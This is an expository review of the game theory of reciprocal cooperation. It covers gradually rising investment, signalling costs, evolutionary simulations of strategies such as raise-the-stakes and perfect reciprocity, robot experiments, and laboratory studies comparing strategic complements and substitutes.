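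In the linear game, suppose investment is useful only up to a ceiling. If Ann raises her investment by one unit, she pays 1 more in every round from now on. In return, Ben raises his investment in the next round, which brings her 3 per unit in that round and every later one. To make this worthwhile for her when δ = 0.8, his increase has to be at least 1/(0.8 × 3) = 0.417 units. On the best path, each increase is exactly 0.417 times the previous one. Investments reach 58% of the ceiling in the first round, 83% in the second and 93% in the third, and they keep getting closer without ever reaching it. If δ is 1/3 or less, increases can never shrink, so they would eventually exceed any ceiling, and no cooperation is possible.

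With diminishing returns, investment stops short of the efficient level. Lockwood and Thomas show that the best path approaches the point where marginal cost divided by marginal benefit equals δ. For B(x) = 4√x and C(x) = x, that point is x = 4δ². At δ = 0.8 the limit is 2.56, compared with an efficient level of 4.

Investment stays below the efficient level because, near that level, the benefit to each player of a further increase by both barely exceeds its cost. A player who holds back while the other goes ahead still saves the full cost, so future increases are too small a reward for making the present one. The loss is modest in this example, where each player ends up earning 3.84 a round instead of 4, and it vanishes as δ approaches 1.

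The same reasoning applies when two people pay for a joint project in instalments. Suppose each unit contributed is eventually worth 0.6 to each of them and δ is 0.8. Under Lockwood and Thomas's formula, each person first pays a sixth of their share, and each later payment is five sixths of the one before.

Irreversibility makes cooperation harder in this model, although it may sound like a helpful commitment. Letting players take back a small fraction of their investment increases the gain from cheating, but it strengthens the punishment by more. Sufficiently patient players can start at the efficient level if they can take back any fraction, however small.

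Cooperation can also grow because it changes the payoffs. In the trade model of Chisik (1998), as countries lower tariffs, they gradually build up capital suited to trading with each other. They would then lose more if cooperation broke down, so they can sustain lower tariffs over time.

### Paying first to change the payoffs

If sunk investment makes cooperation easier to sustain, partners may do better to invest before they start cooperating. In *Cooperation investments*, Lie-Panis and Hilbe model an actor who meets a series of partners, who each decide whether to trust the actor. Being trusted is worth 1 to the actor, who can then give up 0.9 to reciprocate, or cheat and lose the next partner's trust. Even a patient actor with δ = 0.75 will cheat, because the next partner's trust is worth only 0.75 today, less than the 0.9 the actor keeps by cheating.

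Before the first meeting, however, the actor can pay a one-time cost that permanently lowers the cost of reciprocating to 0.5. Training for a profession might have this effect. Reciprocating is then worthwhile for the patient actor, and the whole series of meetings is worth 1.5, valued before the first one. An actor who doesn't pay can still cheat the first partner, which is worth 0.75 at the same point. The patient actor will therefore pay up to the difference, 0.75, even if nobody sees the payment.

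Another kind of payment increases the benefit of each loan. Suppose Ann and Ben have δ = 0.3, just too low to sustain cooperation when b = 3 and c = 1. Each buys an attachment that fits only the other's tractor, which makes every loan worth 4 instead of 3. The threshold for δ falls from 1/3 to 1/4, so they can now cooperate. Ann's purchase makes her own promises more credible because she has more to lose if Ben stops lending.

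### Paying first as a signal

Lie-Panis and Hilbe also consider partners who can see whether the actor has paid. Suppose they trust only actors who have. The patient actor will now pay up to 1.5, because otherwise no one will ever trust it. An impatient actor with δ = 0.25 would pay only to cheat the first partner, which is worth 0.25 to it at the time of payment. At any price above 0.25 and up to 1.5, only the patient actor pays, so partners can tell the two apart. At 0.25 or less, both pay and partners learn nothing from the payment.

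An honest signal lets partners trust investors even when patient actors are rare. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because there is always another equilibrium in which nobody trusts or reciprocates. When Lie-Panis and Hilbe simulated players who imitate successful strategies, cooperation disappeared before the price reached its theoretical limit.

A gift can be a signal too. In *Restrictions on interest and the evolution of trust*, members of a traditional community make interest-free loans to show that they are trustworthy, and the loans signal this because interest is banned.

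Partners can start with a small stake, so that cheats reveal themselves while there is little to steal, or they can require an opening payment larger than anything a cheat could steal, which keeps cheats away. In the linear game with δ = 0.8, two patient partners lose less by starting small. Each gives up at most 2 by playing the first round at almost no stake, while a payment that deters every cheat has to exceed the 3 that a cheat could take. A large opening payment is more attractive if it also improves later payoffs, if a small trial would be useless, or if cheats are patient enough to behave well throughout the trial. Starting small works better when trustworthy partners are rare and betrayal shows up quickly.

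### Mistaking caution for unwillingness

A partner who opens cautiously can look unwilling to give. In the signalling equilibrium, partners distrust anyone who hasn't paid, whatever the reason. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a first stake close to the best split may also indicate that a partner understands the game and intends to cooperate, while a poorly chosen one could reduce trust.

The misreading does lasting harm if it leads Ben to refuse even the smallest practical stake. Suppose Ann proposes a first stake of 0.1, and this lowers Ben's estimate of the chance that she is patient from 20% to 2%. If he is patient with δ = 0.8, he can still cooperate at any stake up to 8 × 0.02 = 0.16, so he accepts. When Ann cooperates, he discovers his mistake, and they have lost very little. But if the smallest practical loan corresponds to a stake of 0.2, he refuses, and they each lose cooperation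 worth 8 today.

Partners who follow fixed response rules may never discover that a cautious opening was a mistake. If they respond steeply to each other's investments, an opening below the level that divides growth from collapse sends investment to zero, even if both hoped to build up. A raise-the-stakes player can also get stuck if the partner replies by investing less than the opening amount.

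Irreversible investments limit the loss from misjudging a partner. If Ben wrongly concludes after the first round that Ann won't increase her investment, he stops increasing his own, and she then does the same. With an investment ceiling of 1 and δ = 0.8, both stay at 58% of the ceiling, and their earnings stay at about 1.17 each per round instead of rising towards 2.

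## Evolutionary models and simulations of reciprocal investment

Whether Ann and Ben's investments climb or collapse depends on their response rules. To study where such rules come from, researchers simulate populations in which players use different strategies, those who earn more have more offspring or imitators, and mutation supplies new strategies. Other models leave out inheritance, and each player instead learns by adjusting their own strategy towards higher payoffs.

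### Raise-the-stakes

The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed raise-the-stakes in 1998 as a rule for partners who can vary how much they give. A player chooses an opening investment and a step size, then compares its investment with its partner's after each round.

- If the partner gave the same amount, the player gives one step more than last time.
- If the partner gave more, the player gives two steps more than last time.
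- If the partner gave less, the player drops to the amount the partner gave.

When investment can vary, a player can cheat subtly by always giving slightly less than the partner. A raise-the-stakes player matches the lower amount, so the cheat misses out on later increases. In Roberts and Sherratt's simulations, the strategy readily invaded a population of players who gave nothing, and cheats could not exploit it effectively. A partner who gives nothing gains only the small opening investment before the raise-the-stakes player also stops giving. Each later attempt to restart cooperation risks only one step of investment.

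Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli objected in 1999 that raise-the-stakes evolves into a defector if the opening investment and the step can take any value. Two almost identical versions of the strategy can then fail to build cooperation. In the table, both players use a step of 0.5, and each pair of numbers lists Ann's investment first.

| Round | Both open at 1 | Ann opens at 1.1, Ben at 1 |
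|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1 |
| 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 2 |
| 10 | 5.5, 5.5 | 1, 2 |

The small difference in round 1 puts the players out of sync. From then on, one of them goes up by two steps while the other drops back, so their investments never build up. The same happens throughout a population in which no two players are exactly alike. A smaller step is then an advantage, because it lowers what a player gives without lowering what the partner gives. If Ann cuts her step to 0.4, she gives about 1.4 a round instead of 1.5 and still receives 1.5.

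Killingback and Doebeli also objected that the strategy ignores diminishing returns. With B(x) = 4√x and C(x) = x, the identical players in the table reach the efficient investment of 4 in round 7, but they keep investing more. In round 31 they invest 16 each and earn nothing, and after that their payoffs are negative.

Sherratt and Roberts replied that real investments come in minimum units. This limits the possible openings and steps, so players with identical strategies meet often. Suppose investments must be whole numbers and everyone opens at 1 and uses a step of 1. Over ten rounds with b = 3 and c = 1, two such players earn 110 each, while a player who opens at 2 earns only 41 when paired with one of them. Selection therefore removes such variants before they become common.

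McAvoy and Hauert conclude that raise-the-stakes succeeds when investment comes in discrete amounts and fails when it is continuous. A minimum unit of investment resolves the first objection but not the second, since the rule still has no stopping point. The experiment in *The development of cooperative relationships* (2003) tested whether people play this way.

### Investing more after a good round

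In 2002 Killingback and Doebeli proposed a rule that doesn't depend on exact matches. The player's next investment is

α + β × (the payoff from the last round),

where α is a fixed amount and β is how strongly the player reacts to doing well. Because a player's payoff depends on both investments, so does the reaction.

Suppose everyone invests almost nothing, and Ann raises her fixed amount slightly. Each extra unit she gives raises Ben's payoff by B′(0), the marginal benefit at zero, so he gives more. His own extra giving costs him C′(0) per unit, which lowers his payoff and restrains his reaction a little. Once both have adjusted, he gives βB′(0)/(1 + βC′(0)) extra units for each of hers. This ratio acts as a response slope, and Ann gains if it exceeds C′(0)/B′(0), the familiar cost-to-benefit ratio. Rearranged, the condition is

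β > C′(0)/[B′(0)² − C′(0)²].

Killingback and Doebeli used a marginal cost of 0.1 and a marginal benefit of 5, which gives a threshold of 0.1/(25 − 0.01), or about 0.004. Players who invest even half a percent of their last payoff in the next round would therefore exceed it. The threshold is so low because the marginal benefit is fifty times the marginal cost. With a marginal benefit of 3 and a marginal cost of 1, the threshold is 1/8.

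Above the threshold, selection favours larger fixed amounts even when nearly everyone gives almost nothing. Below it, selection pushes investment back down. Killingback and Doebeli found that cooperation could evolve gradually from near-zero investment and then persist. A reciprocator among defectors normally needs other reciprocators nearby, but here the population only has to be somewhat responsive already.

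Diminishing returns also stop the rise in investment. With B(x) = 4√x and C(x) = x, two players who each invest a quarter of their last payoff settle at an investment of 0.64 and earn 2.56 a round. This is well below the efficient investment of 4, which raise-the-stakes players overshoot.

Killingback and Doebeli took their inspiration from win-stay, lose-shift, which also reacts to payoffs. André and Day reject the comparison, arguing that a win-stay, lose-shift player either keeps or changes its last move, whereas a payoff-based player chooses a new investment from scratch every round.

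### Can a graded rule last?

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare mutants always do worse than the players already using it. The many combinations of slope and investment that satisfy André and Day's stability condition all meet this standard, but André and Day show that almost all of them are easy to invade.

Take B(x) = 4√x and C(x) = x, and suppose each resident of a population gives 0.5 plus half of what its partner last gave. Residents paired with each other settle at an investment of 1. A mutant appears that gives 0.26 plus 0.8 times what its partner last gave.

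| Pair | Investments | Payoffs per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two residents | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| A mutant and a resident | 1.1 and 1.05 | 2.999 and 3.145 |
| Two mutants | 1.3 and 1.3 | 3.261 and 3.261 |

A mutant earns only about 0.001 less than a resident would when it meets a resident, and 0.116 more than a resident would when it meets another mutant. Mutants therefore earn more on average once they make up about 1% of the population. If their fixed amount is 0.206 instead of 0.26, they differ less from the residents and need to make up less than 0.1% of the population. Halving a mutant's difference from the residents roughly halves its gain from meeting other mutants but quarters its loss from meeting residents.

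Mutants that give less and respond less can also spread, so investment may rise or fall in a population with a slope below 1.

Only perfect reciprocity, with a slope of exactly 1 and investment at the efficient level, closes this gap. André and Day reach the same result for finite populations of any size, where perfect reciprocity is the only strategy that gives no slightly different mutant a better chance of taking over than it would have by luck alone.

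The simplest form of reciprocal investment is the mirror rule, in which a player opens at the efficient level and then copies the partner. A rival can't take advantage of a mirror player because the two end up giving equal amounts. Mirror players earn the highest possible payoff with one another, so they spread whatever their initial share of the population.

Payoff-based rules can't meet this standard. If marginal benefit and marginal cost are both 1 at the efficient level, the overall response is β/(1 + β), which stays below 1 however large β is. A mutant with a slightly different strategy can therefore always invade. The invader may keep investment high or even raise it, so this result is consistent with Killingback and Doebeli's finding that cooperation persists in their simulations.

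Other models of graded investment give less hopeful results. Wahl and Nowak find that with errors, cooperation can emerge only if b(1 − p) > c, where p is the chance of a mistake. With b = 3 and c = 1, this allows any error rate below two thirds, so errors rarely prevent cooperation from starting. But cooperation doesn't last, because more cooperative strategies replace the cautious ones that could resist defectors, and defectors eventually replace the more cooperative strategies. The population either cycles without end or settles into a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

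In *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a generous strategy can persist against similar strategies but can always be invaded by uncooperative ones. Simulations ended anywhere from a stable cooperative mixture to a complete collapse of cooperation, depending on how much mutants tended to differ from their parents. Cooperation was also harder to start and sustain when each extra unit of help took more from the helper than the one before.

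Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about which mutants can appear. When a linear rule has a slope near 1, a small change in its fixed amount greatly changes the investment it leads to. At a slope of 0.95, a fixed amount of 0.2 leads to an investment of 4, while 0.25 leads to 5. Random mutation therefore almost never produces a rule close to perfect reciprocity that also settles at a good level. André and Day say that this is why Wahl and Nowak's simulations didn't find such a rule. In André and Day's simulations, 1% of all mutants were perfect reciprocators, and perfect reciprocity took over once it appeared.

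They defend this choice by arguing that copying a partner is biologically simple, so it should arise more often than a rule with an arbitrary slope and fixed amount. They also assume that a player responds in the same way throughout the relationship. Cooperation would be much harder to maintain if a player could copy the partner early on and stop later.

Other rules that settle at the efficient level earn just as much as perfect reciprocity, so they can become more common by chance. In simulations that allowed many strategies to coexist, these rules let defectors spread, and the presence of defectors then favoured perfect reciprocity again. Perfect reciprocity survived only as part of a mixture of strategies.

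### How populations cycle between cooperation and defection

The same weakness causes the best-known cycle among players who can only cooperate or defect. The cycle begins with a population of defectors, who earn nothing from one another. A small group of players close to tit-for-tat can start to spread because they occasionally meet each other. As they take over, they lose less to defectors and more to their own mistakes, so more forgiving players start to do better.

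Eventually nearly everyone cooperates. Players then rarely have a defection to respond to, so someone who forgives half of all defections earns almost the same as someone who forgives them all. Selection on forgiveness is therefore weak, and the population drifts towards leniency. Once players forgive too often to deter defection (more than two thirds of the time when b = 3 and c = 1), defectors spread, and the cycle can start again.

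Wolfe and Plotkin describe how researchers reached this view. In early simulations by Nowak and Sigmund, players imitated successful strategies. Most populations ended in permanent defection, but tit-for-tat occasionally allowed generous tit-for-tat to spread, which then resisted defectors. When Lorens Imhof and Nowak added a steady supply of mutants, generous tit-for-tat no longer lasted, and populations kept cycling.

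The average level of cooperation depends on how long each phase lasts. Many researchers concluded that cooperation would be common only if the benefit was much larger than the cost.

### Large populations with frequent mutation

In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. In each simulated generation, every player picks a random partner and plays an endlessly repeated game without discounting. Each player then either mutates to a random new strategy or compares payoffs with another player, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other earned more.

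Nowak first used strategies that consist of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.01%, payoffs stayed low in many donation games. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, populations reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested.

Population size mattered even when cooperation was barely worthwhile. When the cost was about 95% of the benefit, the median payoff was 54% of the maximum among 100 players, 97% among 1,000 and 99% among 10,000. The two larger populations reached high cooperation at cost-to-benefit ratios up to 0.997.

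Frequent mutation shortens the phases of defection, because players close to tit-for-tat appear sooner and in greater numbers. In large populations, it can also lengthen the phases of cooperation. Nowak finds that a large population can maintain a diverse mix of strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. In a population of 100, however, more mutation shortened the cooperative phases.

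Higher mutation rates help cooperation only up to a point. With 1,000 players and strong selection, populations spent nearly all their time cooperating at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%. Below 0.01%, they spent more time in defection than in cooperation. Above 5%, new strategies arrived faster than selection could filter them, and populations stayed between cooperation and defection.

### Why earlier results were gloomier

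Many earlier studies assumed mutations were so rare that each new strategy either took over or died out before the next one appeared. Everyone in such a population nearly always uses the same strategy, so a reciprocator has to start alone among defectors, and no diverse community can form to slow the drift into leniency.

The computation required kept simulated populations small. If everyone plays everyone else, 100 players form 4,950 pairs and 10,000 players form almost 50 million. Nowak has each player choose a single partner, so 10,000 players need only 10,000 games. Having each player choose up to 100 partners made no visible difference to the results. In 2023 Josef Tkadlec, Christian Hilbe and Nowak found that mutation promotes cooperation in the donation game, but they studied populations of 100 and 200. For the same population size, Nowak's new simulations agree with theirs.

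The results also depend on how mutation produces new strategies. Nowak gives each of a new strategy's four probabilities a one-in-three chance of being almost 0 and a one-in-three chance of being almost 1, so one mutant in 81 is practically tit-for-tat. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, such a mutant appears about every eight generations. If mutation drew all four probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, only one mutant in 160,000 would have each probability within 0.05 of tit-for-tat's. Nowak reports that evenly drawn mutants make the process far less effective. He also notes that in two earlier studies, cooperation evolved less readily when mutants resembled their parents.

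Leaving out discounting also makes the most extreme results look stronger than they are. Cooperation requires δ ≥ c/b, so when the cost is 99.7% of the benefit, even players who value future payoffs as much as present ones would need a relationship that lasts 333 rounds on average.

### What a longer memory adds

Nowak also let players respond to the previous two rounds, so each strategy has 16 probabilities. One round of memory was enough for the donation game. Players needed the second round in some snowdrift games, where the best move in a single round is the opposite of the partner's. In many of these games, two players earn the most by taking turns cooperating.

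Players with one round of memory could keep swapping roles every round if Nowak started them with strategies that did so. When they started from random strategies, they often adopted rules that kept the same player cooperating for long periods. Inefficient versions of these rules then replaced the efficient one, and role-swapping players could not return. With two rounds of memory, populations avoided this outcome and reached the maximum payoff in almost every game.

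Players with a short memory often have to forgive mistakes at random, but a player who remembers two rounds can also repair them with a fixed routine. Nowak restricted players to cooperating almost always or almost never after each outcome. With one round of memory, the 16 possible strategies failed in most games. With two rounds, the 65,536 possible strategies succeeded in all of them.

### Robots that never learned to reciprocate

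All these models let one mutation produce a working reciprocator. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, removed this assumption by simulating robots that had to carry out reciprocity with a body and a neural network. The robots searched for food in pairs, and each robot's network had 182 connections that could mutate. Sometimes a robot got stuck. Its partner could free it five times faster than it would free itself, but lost foraging time by helping.

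André and Nolfi found that helping evolved among robots without memory when partners were clones, but not when they were unrelated. They then gave unrelated robots an extra input showing how often their partner had helped them before. After 2,000 generations in each of ten runs, these robots foraged well but helped no more than those without memory, and their partner's past help made no difference to their behaviour.

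André and Nolfi could breed an efficient reciprocator by directly rewarding robots for helping partners who had helped them, so the networks were capable of reciprocity. Reciprocators also did better than selfish robots once they were common enough. Neither inability nor lack of benefit therefore explains why reciprocity did not evolve on its own. When André and Nolfi added about one bred reciprocator per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

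The obstacle was the number of changes needed to turn a selfish robot into a reciprocator. Among 62 reciprocators that André and Nolfi bred to be as similar as possible to a selfish robot, the closest still differed from it at 15 places in the network, and on average they differed at 25. Early mutants that helped conditionally did it badly. Some focused so much on their partner that they didn't eat, and others collided with the partner and couldn't get free. Selection would normally refine a crude ability over many generations, but reciprocity is advantageous only when other reciprocators are already common, so the crude versions disappeared before they could improve.

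Starting with robots that always helped did not solve the problem, because helping declined before it could become conditional. Pairing robots with clones half the time and then removing the clones did not solve it either.

These results fit Nowak's better than they first appear. André and Nolfi calculated that if selfish robots, helpers and reciprocators were a single mutation apart, small populations would cycle and large ones would settle into a mostly cooperative mixture. The two studies differ mainly in how often a competent reciprocator appears. The robot results are also evidence against André and Day's suggestion that copying a partner is simple enough to arise often. However, they come from only one robot design, and an animal that already recognises its partners and remembers their behaviour might need fewer changes to evolve reciprocity.

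André and Nolfi suggest a way reciprocity could evolve that they didn't test with their robots. If some helping already exists for selfish reasons, and each player's help is worth more when the partner helps too, as in a joint project, then a player benefits immediately from adjusting its help to what the partner gives, even if nobody else does so. This strategic complementarity could therefore let selection gradually improve conditional behaviour, and reciprocity could then raise investment above its original level.

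### Taking turns in a changing environment

Most of these simulations have both players move at once, whereas animals that groom each other or share food often take turns. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, simulated a population of players who take turns in the donation game and respond to both players' latest moves. They compared two games with a fixed benefit, one high and one low, with a third in which the benefit became high after both players had cooperated and could fall after a defection.

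Players cooperated 28% of the time when the benefit was always high, 13% when it was always low, and 48% when it depended on their behaviour. Cooperation was highest in the third case, even though the benefit was sometimes low, because defecting led to both retaliation from the partner and a less valuable partnership.

The second penalty alone can be enough to deter defection. Suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner a benefit of 3 after mutual cooperation and 2 otherwise. Even if Ben always cooperates, Ann gains nothing by defecting, because she saves 1 but receives 1 less from his next gift. Sun and colleagues prove that when the difference between the two benefits is at least the cost of cooperating, every strategy that sustains mutual cooperation is an equilibrium with itself. Drift into leniency would then no longer make defection profitable.

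Sun and colleagues find that when the benefit of cooperation can change, less cooperation generally evolves if players take turns than if they move simultaneously. Earlier studies had found little difference when the benefit was fixed. Players who move simultaneously face the same conditions in each round, so both suffer from any damage. When players alternate, a defector can sometimes leave more of the damage to the partner.

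### Players who learn

Learning can replace mutation as the source of new behaviour. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who responded only to their partner's last move and adjusted their own strategies instead of copying others. The cost of cooperation was half its benefit, so cooperating more raised a player's payoff only against partners with a response slope above 1/2.

The population ended in permanent defection when everyone learned at the same speed, but close to generous tit-for-tat when some learned quickly and others slowly, even though the average speed was the same in both cases.

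Both populations began with random strategies and went through the same early collapse. At first the average partner responded too weakly for players to benefit from cooperating, so they became less forgiving until they almost never answered a defection with cooperation. They also became less likely to return cooperation, but slow learners had changed less. Some still returned nearly every cooperative move while forgiving almost no defections, which made them close to tit-for-tat. Their strong responses made cooperation worthwhile for the faster learners, who began to return to it. Once responses were strong enough, players also became more forgiving.

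Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning speeds after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had started with varied speeds still reached generous tit-for-tat when all its members were switched to the same, sufficiently low speed. A population that had started with equal speeds did not recover when it was given varied ones at that stage. The outcome depended on whether any strong reciprocators had survived the collapse.

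Unlike populations of imitators with mutation, these learners don't keep cycling, because nobody gains by changing once everyone forgives exactly up to the limit. Small random changes in how players learn can also lead a population with equal learning speeds to a similar outcome, but even with these changes, two players who learn only from each other still end in mutual defection. In these simulations, cooperation depends on a population in which some strong reciprocators remain, which a single pair can't provide.

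A single learner may do better if the other players already reciprocate. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed one learner in a population whose members gave more to players with good reputations. Trial-and-error learning algorithms learned to give everyone the same amount. They failed to link later rewards to the gifts that had produced them, since each gift affected the learner's reputation with many other players. Lin and colleagues' own method first estimates how others respond, then calculates how a change in giving would affect the learner's rewards. It achieved 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, in a population whose rules for reciprocating stayed fixed.

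## Experiments that compare strategic complements and substitutes

In the donation game, complementarity comes only from how players respond to each other. To test how the stage game's payoffs affect cooperation, economists have had pairs of people repeatedly play games of strategic complements, where the best response to a more generous partner is to give more, and games of strategic substitutes, where it is to give less.

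### Matched games with a known end

In earlier experiments on competing firms, players who set prices tended to collude more than players who set quantities. Prices are usually strategic complements and quantities strategic substitutes, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including how much players could gain by colluding. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, designed two games without these other differences. In each round, each player chooses a number from 0 to 28.

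| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's choice in the one-round equilibrium | 14 | 14 |
| Each player's choice at the best joint outcome | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Payoff in the one-round equilibrium | 27.71 | 27.71 |
| Payoff at the best joint outcome | 41.94 | 41.94 |
| Payoff from the best reply to 25.5 | 60.14 | 60.14 |
| Slope of the best response | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Best reply to 25.5 | 17.4 | 10.6 |

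The players were 110 students at Tilburg University, who stayed in the same pairs for 30 paid rounds and knew when the game would end. About half played versions with the scale reversed, so that low numbers were cooperative. Reversing the scale made no significant difference, so the results below combine both versions.

Potters and Suetens measured cooperation on a scale where 0 means a pair's average choice was at the one-round equilibrium and 1 means it was at the best joint outcome.

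| Rounds | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 1–15 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 16–30 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| All | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The difference in round 1 was small enough to be chance, so most of the gap developed as partners reacted to each other.

The same number of pairs reached stable full cooperation in each game, 11 of 28 with complements and 11 of 27 with substitutes. Pairs with complements got there sooner, after 7 rounds on average instead of 14. Once both partners had chosen the best joint outcome in the same round, they nearly always stayed there until the last few rounds. Potters and Suetens take the collapse of cooperation at the end as a sign that these pairs cooperated largely for strategic reasons.

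Most of the overall difference came from the other 33 pairs. They averaged 0.20 with complements and −0.08 with substitutes, which is slightly less cooperative than the one-round equilibrium.

### Cooperators paired with best-responders

Potters and Suetens had expected more cooperation with complements because of an argument by John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman, which Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr later developed. Suppose some people try to cooperate while others, called best-responders, choose whatever earns them the most in the current round. When a cooperator raises their choice, a best-responder partly follows if choices are complements and lowers their own if choices are substitutes. The same mix of people therefore produces higher average choices with complements.

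For example, if Ann chooses 25.5 and Ben best-responds, he chooses 17.4 with complements and 10.6 with substitutes. The pair then scores 0.65 on the cooperation scale with complements and 0.35 with substitutes, although Ben is equally selfish in both games.

A higher score doesn't always mean that the pair is better off. In this example, Ann and Ben together earn about 66 with complements and 71 with substitutes, because Ben's exploitation hurts Ann more with complements. However, Potters and Suetens report that measuring cooperation by payoffs leads to the same conclusions in their experiment.

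They also simulated a population of cooperative and uncooperative players. They set the share of cooperative players at about 63%, so that 40% of pairs would be two cooperators, matching the share who reached full cooperation in the laboratory. Another 46% of pairs were mixed. The simulation reproduced the main patterns, including the faster climb to full cooperation with complements. With complements, a best-responder partly matches a cooperator's increase, which looks encouraging, so the cooperator tries again sooner. The faster climb disappeared when cooperators' willingness to try again no longer depended on how their partner had responded.

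### Following a partner when self-interest points the other way

If everyone had best-responded, a one-unit increase by one partner would have led the other to increase by about 0.30 with complements and decrease by about 0.30 with substitutes. In the experiment, the other partner increased on average in both games, by 0.31 with complements and 0.14 with substitutes.

Potters and Suetens attribute this to reciprocal players, whose responses create complementarity here as they do in the donation game. They call this endogenous strategic complementarity. It adds to the existing complementarity in the game with strategic complements and works against the substitutability in the game with strategic substitutes.

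| Pairs | Response with complements | Response with substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached stable full cooperation | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Did not | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The substitutes game gives clearer evidence of reciprocity. Among less successful pairs with complements, the response of 0.28 is about what best-responding alone would produce, so we can infer little from it about their motives. But best-responding can't explain why successful pairs with substitutes followed each other's moves. Among the other pairs with substitutes, the response of 0.06 was too small to distinguish from zero, which is consistent with reciprocity and self-interest roughly cancelling out.

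### The same games with an uncertain end

Mermer and colleagues had 160 students play the same two games, but changed how the relationships ended. After every round there was a 90% chance of another, so a relationship lasted ten rounds on average. Each student played at least 20 of these repeated games, with a new randomly chosen partner each time.

Complements no longer produced more cooperation than substitutes. The average choice was 18.70 with complements and 19.09 with substitutes, or 0.41 and 0.44 on the cooperation scale. Cooperation with complements was similar to that in the earlier experiment, but cooperation with substitutes was more than twice as high as before.

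Behind these similar averages were two opposite differences:

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative choices, first rounds | 5% | 18% |
| Fully cooperative choices, all rounds | 14% | 27% |
| Average of all other choices | 17.59 | 16.65 |

Full cooperation was more common with substitutes, and the gap in first rounds widened with experience. By the end of the experiment, about a quarter of students with substitutes cooperated fully in the first round, while the share with complements was still around 5%. Students who did not cooperate fully chose somewhat higher numbers with complements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

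Students again followed their partners more closely with complements. Excluding fully cooperative choices, students whose partners chose one unit higher chose on average 0.78 units higher in the next round with complements and 0.58 units higher with substitutes. These figures compare levels of choice, so they partly reflect lasting differences in cooperation between pairs. The earlier figures of 0.31 and 0.14 compare changes from round to round, which can understate slower responses. On either measure, the product of two partners' slopes is below 1, so the average response would not sustain a spiral by itself. Reaching full cooperation also depended on someone willing to aim for it.

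The published version, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), emphasises when the two effects occur. First-round choices were significantly more cooperative with substitutes, but this advantage did not last, because players with complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves.

### Small steps and a full opening offer

Mermer and colleagues attribute the cautious openings with complements to the risk of cooperating alone. Their adapted thresholds for the chance of another round, which account for this risk, are 0.870 for complements and 0.518 for substitutes. The actual chance of 0.90 exceeds both, but only narrowly for complements.

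These thresholds are based on the best reply to 25.5 as the uncooperative choice. Using the one-round equilibrium of 14 instead brings them closer together, to 0.783 and 0.664, but cooperation is still riskier with complements.

Risk also depends on how far Ann moves. Potters and Suetens point out that a player who moves a little above the one-round equilibrium, and whose partner best-responds, gains with complements but loses with substitutes. The table, calculated from the payoff formulas, shows how the size of Ann's move changes her payoff per round once Ben has best-responded, compared with both players choosing 14.

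| Ann's choice | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| 20 | −3.8 | −6.8 |
| 23 | −11.9 | −11.9 |
| 25.5 | −21.8 | −17.0 |

With a selfish partner, Ann does better with complements if she raises her choice modestly, and better with substitutes if she goes straight to full cooperation. Complements therefore suit pairs who build up cooperation gradually, while substitutes suit pairs who try to cooperate fully from the start.

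This may be why the two experiments had different results. Over 30 rounds with the same partner, pairs had time to increase their cooperation gradually. In the other experiment, each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another, so a relationship had only a 53% chance of lasting at least 7 rounds and a 25% chance of lasting at least 14. Mermer and colleagues similarly suggest that full cooperation in their experiment depended more on players taking the risk in the first round.

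A longer relationship also makes that risk less important. Suppose Ann must choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting, and the only choices in each round are 25.5 and the best reply to it. Mermer and colleagues calculate that in the game with an uncertain end, tit-for-tat is the better strategy if she puts the chance of a reciprocal partner above 39% with complements or 4% with substitutes. The same calculation for 30 rounds gives 13% and 1%. Complements are riskier in both games, but the difference is much smaller in the longer one.

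### When players commit to a plan

Embrey, Mengel and Peeters (2018), in *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion*, varied how easily players could change their strategies. Each of the 288 students played ten repeated games, in which every round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. Students chose an opening move and a reply to each of the partner's four possible moves. Some had to keep this plan for the whole repeated game, although they could pay a small fee to depart from it in a single round. Others could revise it after any round for a smaller fee.

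Students with fixed plans cooperated more with substitutes than with complements. In the first rounds of the last four games, 35% chose the fully cooperative action with substitutes and 20% with complements. When students could revise their plans, the order reversed, with 37% cooperating fully with substitutes and 44% with complements. Cooperation clearly increased with complements, but the evidence for the reversal is weaker.

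The payoff to a cooperator whose partner chose the best reply was 23 in both games, so this loss cannot explain the result with fixed plans. Other mismatches hurt cooperators more with complements. A cooperator whose partner chose the one-round equilibrium action earned 14 with complements and 25 with substitutes, and the lowest possible payoffs were 7 and 23, respectively. Embrey and colleagues suggest that players feared ending up with incompatible plans, and that being able to revise a plan reduced this fear most where a mismatch would hurt most.

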